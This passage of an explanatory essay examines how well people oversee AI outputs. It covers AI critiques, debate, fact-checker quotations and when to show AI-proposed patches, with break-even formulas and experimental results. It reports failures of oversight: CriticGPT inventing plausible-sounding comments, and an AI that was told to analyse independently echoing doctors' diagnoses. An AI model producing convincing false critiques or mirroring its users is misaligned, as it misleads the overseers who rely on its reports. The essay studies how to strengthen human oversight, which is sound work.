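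That is a low standard, because a grader could also just accept whatever the AI says. If people kept responding as they do in the table, an adviser that was right 75% of the time would bring them to about 72% accuracy, which is below the adviser's own. They would do better than the adviser only if it was right less than about 70% of the time. People might well respond differently to an adviser they knew was usually right, but another experiment had much the same result. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions on law, medicine and an invented language with help from an older OpenAI model whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%.

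Oversight is meant to catch the AI's mistakes as well as raise average accuracy. A grader who always accepts the AI's answer catches none, but the people in Rahman's experiment still reached the right answer in 37% of the sessions where GPT-4o argued for the wrong one.

Showing people arguments for both sides may protect them. In Rahman's experiment, people who watched two copies of GPT-4o argue against each other improved from 63.2% to 70.1%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific topics, with 507 people across its experiments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing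 between two answers. In Recchia's experiment, arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong but brought no clear gain overall.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a pointer in grading. It asked online workers to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was only 60.5% accurate.

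Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the hidden verdict was wrong, the quotations did not lower accuracy (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A quotation with a link shows graders where to look but leaves the diagnosis to them, much like the box around a polyp.

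The result applies to sentences on which the AI fact-checker was less accurate than the people. Over the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%, so workers would have done better by following every verdict than by relying on their own judgment. The best arrangement reached 91.3% accuracy by using the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and giving the other sentences, along with the quotations, to several workers.

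The benefit also disappeared in a later round, when the workers had more practice. The quotations no longer helped, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made the workers less accurate than they were with no help. A company that tested its critiques on new graders could therefore keep showing them long after they had started to make graders less accurate.

A shared critique can also make graders less independent. In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a scientific paper using the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but if one critique did sway all the graders, averaging their grades would cancel out fewer individual mistakes.

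It is unclear how much of this is used in ordinary training. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to give its graders critiques. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using *scalable oversight* in production. The term covers critiques, debate and other ways of helping people supervise AI that may be more capable than they are.

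### When confirming a flaw is easier than finding it

Critiques help a grader only if it is easier to confirm a flaw than to find it. This is clearly true of some puzzles that Saunders and colleagues used. In one, the model had to set nine letters to true or false so that every rule in a long list held. The critique cited the rule "g is false, or f is true, or a is true". A grader can confirm that the answer breaks this rule by looking up those three letters, but finding the broken rule unaided could mean checking the whole list.

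Some flaws in ordinary answers are easy to confirm. If the alleged flaw is a quotation missing from the source, the grader can search the source for it. If a critique includes an input that makes a program fail, the grader can run the program on that input. But the grader also has to know what the program should do. A test in which every guest cancels would show that the patched version of the restaurant's booking program bills the organiser for the whole dinner, but a grader who thought the restaurant charged for cancellations would see nothing wrong.

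Other critiques are as hard to judge as the answer itself. CriticGPT made two comments on a short encryption program. It said that the program loaded its encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that the program threw away a tag that shows whether someone has altered the message. According to McAleese and colleagues, at least one of the comments in this review is invented. Both sound expert, and a grader who does not know the library has no quick way to tell which to believe.

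The contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews was better overall. They agreed much more when they had a description of a particular bug and had to say whether a review mentioned it, which is why McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mainly on inserted bugs. In ordinary grading no one has such a description, and a scoring model trained on graders' preferences could reward critiques for sounding right.

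Some mistakes, such as omissions, are not in one place that a critique can point to. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran current AI models and two commercial review tools on them. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Even if a critique reported an omission, the grader might have to read the whole paper to check that the information was missing.

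False critiques may also be most common where they are hardest to check. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a similar test on papers in astrophysics and machine learning, found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems, but half of the false positives concerned mathematics. A grader may have to work through the derivation to dismiss one of those.

A common way to handle a critique that is too hard to judge is to split it into smaller questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that this helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that experts may still disagree about some parts. For example, they may disagree about how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is secretly working against its developers. Saunders and colleagues add that the questions can be circular. Judging a climate change plan may require an economic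 forecast, and judging that forecast may require a climate prediction.

Trębacz and colleagues report that their AI reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing that went into writing the code. This result compares the computing needed to find bugs with that needed to write code, and it covers only bugs that people had already confirmed. It therefore does not show whether people can confirm the flaws an AI finds.

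*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) assigns two error rates to each check a grader makes, one for how often the check passes a false claim and one for how often the grader carries it out wrongly. If the rates are 5% and 10%, a false critique gets through at most 15% of the time. Searching a document for an exact quotation keeps both rates low. When a grader can only judge whether a comment about encryption sounds plausible, both could be high, and asking the same grader again would hardly reduce them.

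A critique that lists no problems gives the grader nothing to confirm. The grader can prove an answer wrong by finding one broken rule, but proving it right means checking every rule, which is the work the critique was supposed to save. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, the same mistake as assuming a mammogram is normal because the software marked nothing on it.

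## Deciding whether to follow the pointer and whether to show the remedy

When a finding has a good location but a doubtful remedy, someone has to decide whether to look where the tool points and whether to show the proposed remedy to the person who looks. Each decision depends on whether the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, as in the break-even formula for imperfect aids. The gains and losses differ between the two decisions, so it can be worth following a tool's pointers without showing its remedies.

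### When to follow a pointer

An overseer should follow a tool's pointers if

pB > k + M.

Here p is the precision, B is the benefit of finding a real problem, and k is the effort of inspecting one marked place. M is the expected loss per mark from spending less effort searching unmarked places. B, k and M need the same unit, such as hours of work. B should include only what the tool adds. If a programmer would have found the bug anyway after an hour's search, B is about one hour, no matter how serious the bug is.

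In the 1,000-file example, 16 of the 65 marks were right. Suppose that finding a defect saves 10 hours of later trouble and that inspecting a file takes half an hour. Suppose also that the marks lead programmers to overlook one unmarked defect they would otherwise have caught, which adds 10 hours of trouble, or about 0.15 hours per mark. Then pB is about 2.5 hours and k + M is about 0.65 hours, so the pointers are well worth following even though three in four are false.

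The decision was much closer for the older mammography software. Only about 9 of its 2,060 marks per 1,000 women were right, so B had to be more than 200 times k + M. Glancing at a mark takes little effort, so the decision depended mostly on M, the neglect of unmarked areas.

M matters when deciding whether to use the tool at all. Once people have the marks and have changed how they search, an extra mark is worth following if pB is greater than k.

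### When to show the remedy

Now suppose that the location is right. The overseer should see the remedy if

qs > v + (1 − q)uh.

In this formula, q is the chance that the remedy is right, s is the work that a right remedy saves, and v is the work of checking a remedy. The rate at which the overseer accepts wrong remedies is u, and h is the harm from accepting one. The overseer spends v on every remedy, but h occurs only when the remedy is wrong and they accept it.

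Two-thirds of the patches in Kroah-Hartman's Linux trial were right, which makes q 2/3. The other figures here are invented. Suppose a right patch saves 2 hours, checking any patch takes half an hour, and an accepted wrong patch costs 30 hours to trace and undo. The average saving, qs, is 1.33 hours, which leaves 0.83 hours after checking. If the overseer accepted every wrong patch, the average harm would be 10 hours per finding. The break-even acceptance rate is therefore

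u = (qs − v) / ((1 − q)h) = 0.83 / 10, or about 8%.

In a batch of 60 patches, the 40 right ones save 80 hours and checking all 60 takes 30, for a gain of 50 hours. Accepting one of the 20 wrong patches cuts the gain to 20 hours, and accepting a second turns it into a loss of 10. It is therefore better to withhold the patches if reviewers are expected to accept two or more wrong ones per batch.

If overseers accepted wrong patches as often as Eladawy's students did (68%), about 93% of patches would have to be right for showing them to be worthwhile.

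The table gives the break-even u for other values of v and h, with q still at 2/3 and s at 2 hours.

| Time to check a patch (v) | h = 3 hours | h = 10 hours | h = 30 hours | h = 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Always show | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| 30 minutes | 83% | 25% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 1 hour | 33% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 1.5 hours | Never show | Never show | Never show | Never show |

If a mistake takes only three hours to undo, even a careless overseer should usually see the patch, but if it takes 100 hours, hardly anyone is careful enough for seeing the patch to be worthwhile. If each check takes 1.5 hours, the patches take up more time than they save, even for an overseer who never accepts a wrong one.

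More careful checking raises v but should lower u. In the main example, lowering u by one percentage point saves 0.1 hours per finding, so an extra half hour of checking saves time overall only if it lowers u by more than five points.

The formula also assumes that overseers accept every correct remedy. If they accept only a share a of them, the saving is qas instead of qs. People make mistakes without help too, so u should count only the extra mistakes that the remedy causes. The formula leaves out the time that everyone who sees a remedy may spend checking it. That time is why hiding patches from reviewers helped at Meta.

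In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues derived a similar rule for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Their rule is to show a suggestion if checking and editing it should take less time than writing the code. The rule includes time but not harm, which amounts to setting h to zero. In the example above, it would favour showing the patches whenever more than 25% were right, however many bad ones people accepted.

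One practical method predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion and hides those that seem likely to be rejected. A study using records from 535 programmers estimated that this method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, 95% of which programmers would have rejected anyway. This saves time, but it does not stop a wrong suggestion that looks right, because programmers are likely to accept it.

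### Remedies for places where nothing is wrong

Tools also attach remedies to false marks, where a remedy cannot save any work. If the overseer sees a remedy with every mark, the condition becomes

pqs > v + p(1 − q)uh + (1 − p)u₀h₀,

where u₀ is the share of needless remedies that overseers accept and h₀ is the harm each one does. Some needless changes are harmless, but one of the patches for curl would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to fix.

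The curl scan located a real problem in 41 of 45 findings, so p was 0.91. With the other figures from the patch example, and the same acceptance rate and harm for needless patches, the break-even u falls from 8% to 6%. At a precision of 25%, the patches save an average of 20 minutes per mark and take 30 minutes to check, so showing them all would lose time even if no one accepted a bad one.

A simple improvement is to hide the remedy until the overseer has confirmed the problem. The overseer then spends no time on remedies for marks they recognise as false, and the rule for correctly located findings applies again, except to the few false marks they confirm by mistake.

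### Estimating the terms

An organisation can estimate most of these quantities from its own work.

| Term | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| p | Mix a random sample of marked and unmarked places, and have experts judge them without knowing which are which |
| B | Look up what similar problems cost when no one caught them early |
| k, v, s | Time people's work, showing the remedy for a random half of the findings |
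| M | Turn the marks off in some randomly chosen areas, plant errors that the tool does not mark, and compare how many people find with the marks on and off |
| q | Test a random sample of remedies thoroughly, including some that passed the usual tests |
| u | Plant remedies known to be wrong and count how many people accept |
| h | Trace what earlier bad changes cost |

The experts should not see the tool's verdicts, which could sway them. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend this for AI judges, models that grade the output of other medical AI. They also recommend checking a random sample of cases where the person and the AI agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Sending only the doubtful cases to an expert would miss these shared mistakes and any errors the AI does not recognise as doubtful.

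A log of accepted remedies is a poor substitute for planted ones. Suppose people accept 42 of 60 patches, and a later check finds that two of the 42 were wrong. About 5% of the accepted patches were wrong, but u is the share of wrong patches that people accept. If the 18 rejected patches were all wrong too, people accepted 2 of 20 wrong patches, so u is 10%, which is above the break-even rate in the example.

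Planted wrong remedies have to be as plausible as the tool's real mistakes, and someone has to remove any that people accept before they do harm. Planting only a few also leaves the acceptance rate uncertain. If people accept none of 20 planted remedies, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. It takes about 35 with no acceptances to be 95% confident that the rate is below 8%.

The harm h may be the hardest to estimate, because a few severe mistakes can account for most of it and an organisation may not have made one yet. It is safer to try several values, as in the table, and see whether the decision changes.

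The estimates can also go out of date when the tool changes. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial systems that write medical notes, in which changing only the AI judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

A single accuracy figure cannot replace these estimates, because accuracy can be high even when precision is low, as in the 1,000-file example. In an invented case from Abou Mrad and colleagues, an AI judge labels 100 medical notes as safe or unsafe, misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. Its accuracy is 90% whether 50 notes are unsafe or only five, but p is 0.9 with 50 unsafe notes and 0 with five. Accuracy at finding problems also does not measure how good the remedies are or how often people accept bad ones.

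### Recording one's own judgement first

If u is too high, the overseer can try to lower it instead of withholding the remedy. One method is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible abnormalities. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

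Those who answered first reported 65% of the abnormalities that the AI flagged, compared with 71% for the others. On abnormalities that experts usually agree on, they did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% correct instead of 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% instead of 96%). These differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not take the radiologists significantly longer. But they then changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. The method seems to have protected them from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general. In the patch example, cutting u from 10% to 5% would make the patches worth showing only if people still accepted at least three-quarters of the right ones.

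Doctors in a newer trial were more willing to change their minds. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they gave their own opinion first, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. Giving their own opinion first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when they saw the AI's first. The differences between the two AI groups in score and time could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

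The trial also revealed a problem with asking for a second opinion. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. In the group where the AI went first, its list included all three of a doctor's unaided diagnoses in only 3% of cases. A system should therefore produce its opinion before it receives the person's answer, even if it shows the opinion later.

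Advice that comes late can still help. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 clinicians to decide quickly whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or a procedure for a brain injury. An AI display summarised each patient's condition as information came in, and for some patients it added a recommendation at the end, when many clinicians had already answered. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions. With the recommendation added, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI, and decisions took no longer.

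Clinicians abandoned 2 of their 31 correct answers after seeing a wrong recommendation, and corrected 15 of their 66 wrong answers after seeing a right one. The first figure suggests that u is about 6% among people who already have the right answer, but 31 answers are too few to show that it is below 8%.

### Making people stop and think

Answering first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick decision so the person thinks it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such steps in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The three steps were answering before seeing the AI's suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, and clicking a button to see it.

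The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. The table shows which ingredient people picked for those meals.

| | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| AI suggestion with a forcing step | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing made the AI's mistakes less harmful, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, forcing made no significant difference. The three steps worked about equally well.

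The AI in this experiment made mistakes about location, pointing to the wrong ingredient. When the researchers counted the ingredient and its replacement together, forcing lowered acceptance of the AI's wrong answers only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about wrong remedies. Even if forcing cut acceptance of wrong patches by a quarter, as it did for wrong locations, an overseer who accepted 20% of them would still accept 15%.

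Forcing also helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard, so the overseers who most need it may benefit least. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Another approach is to leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a person chooses a possible answer to explore and the AI supplies evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, would see which symptoms fit and which do not.

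In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of withholding an AI's prediction from people using its evidence. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. People who saw no prediction agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong (53% instead of 74%) and disagreed with it more often when it was right (24% instead of 18%). Their estimates were better overall and took no longer.

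The AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any method that makes people rely on it less. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, they would miss good advice more often than they avoided bad advice once its accuracy rose above about 76%. Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. For one house, the evidence clearly favoured the wrong price, and everyone followed it.

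Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit when 375 people estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. People who could open the evidence for and against took about 52 seconds per estimate, against 41 for people with no help or only a recommendation, and were no more accurate. Only 63% opened the evidence every time. But lay people guessing prices and incomes may not behave like experts, and Miller meant his approach for more serious decisions.

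A newer experiment with experts supports showing the remedy, even when it is often wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of experts had already rated every option.

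| AI advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

The only significant difference in physicians' choices was between showing the recommended treatment and showing the options to avoid, so the experiment does not prove that a recommendation is better than no advice. But physicians who saw the recommendations did far better than if they had followed every one. When a recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different dose, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away.

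The formula for showing a remedy assumes that a wrong remedy is useless at best. If a wrong remedy is usually close to a right one and the overseer can tell which way to adjust it, withholding it could be a mistake. Such near misses may be common with doses but, judging by Eladawy's students, less common with software patches.

A log of acceptances would also count an adjusted treatment as a rejection. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust and acceptance miss some of the ways doctors use AI successfully.

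### Reproducing the problem before seeing the patch

In software, the overseer can also reproduce the problem before looking at the patch. This confirms the location, but a patch that only stops the crash, like the one for the restaurant's program, would still pass the same test. The programmer should therefore write down the correct result in advance, here that the bill closes at zero, and check the patched program against it. Kroah-Hartman's hardware-test rule similarly requires proof that a patch works.

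No study seems to have directly measured how much this lowers u, but there is some reason to expect it to help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A test with a known right result makes checking much easier.

The time a test adds depends on who writes it. If the test adds half an hour to each check in the patch example, the break-even u falls from 8% to 3%, so the test has to prevent nearly all wrong acceptances. If an AI writes the steps and the overseer spends six extra minutes, the break-even u is about 7%. The overseer should still decide what the right result is, because an AI that treats an empty guest list as one guest could write a test with the wrong expected bill.
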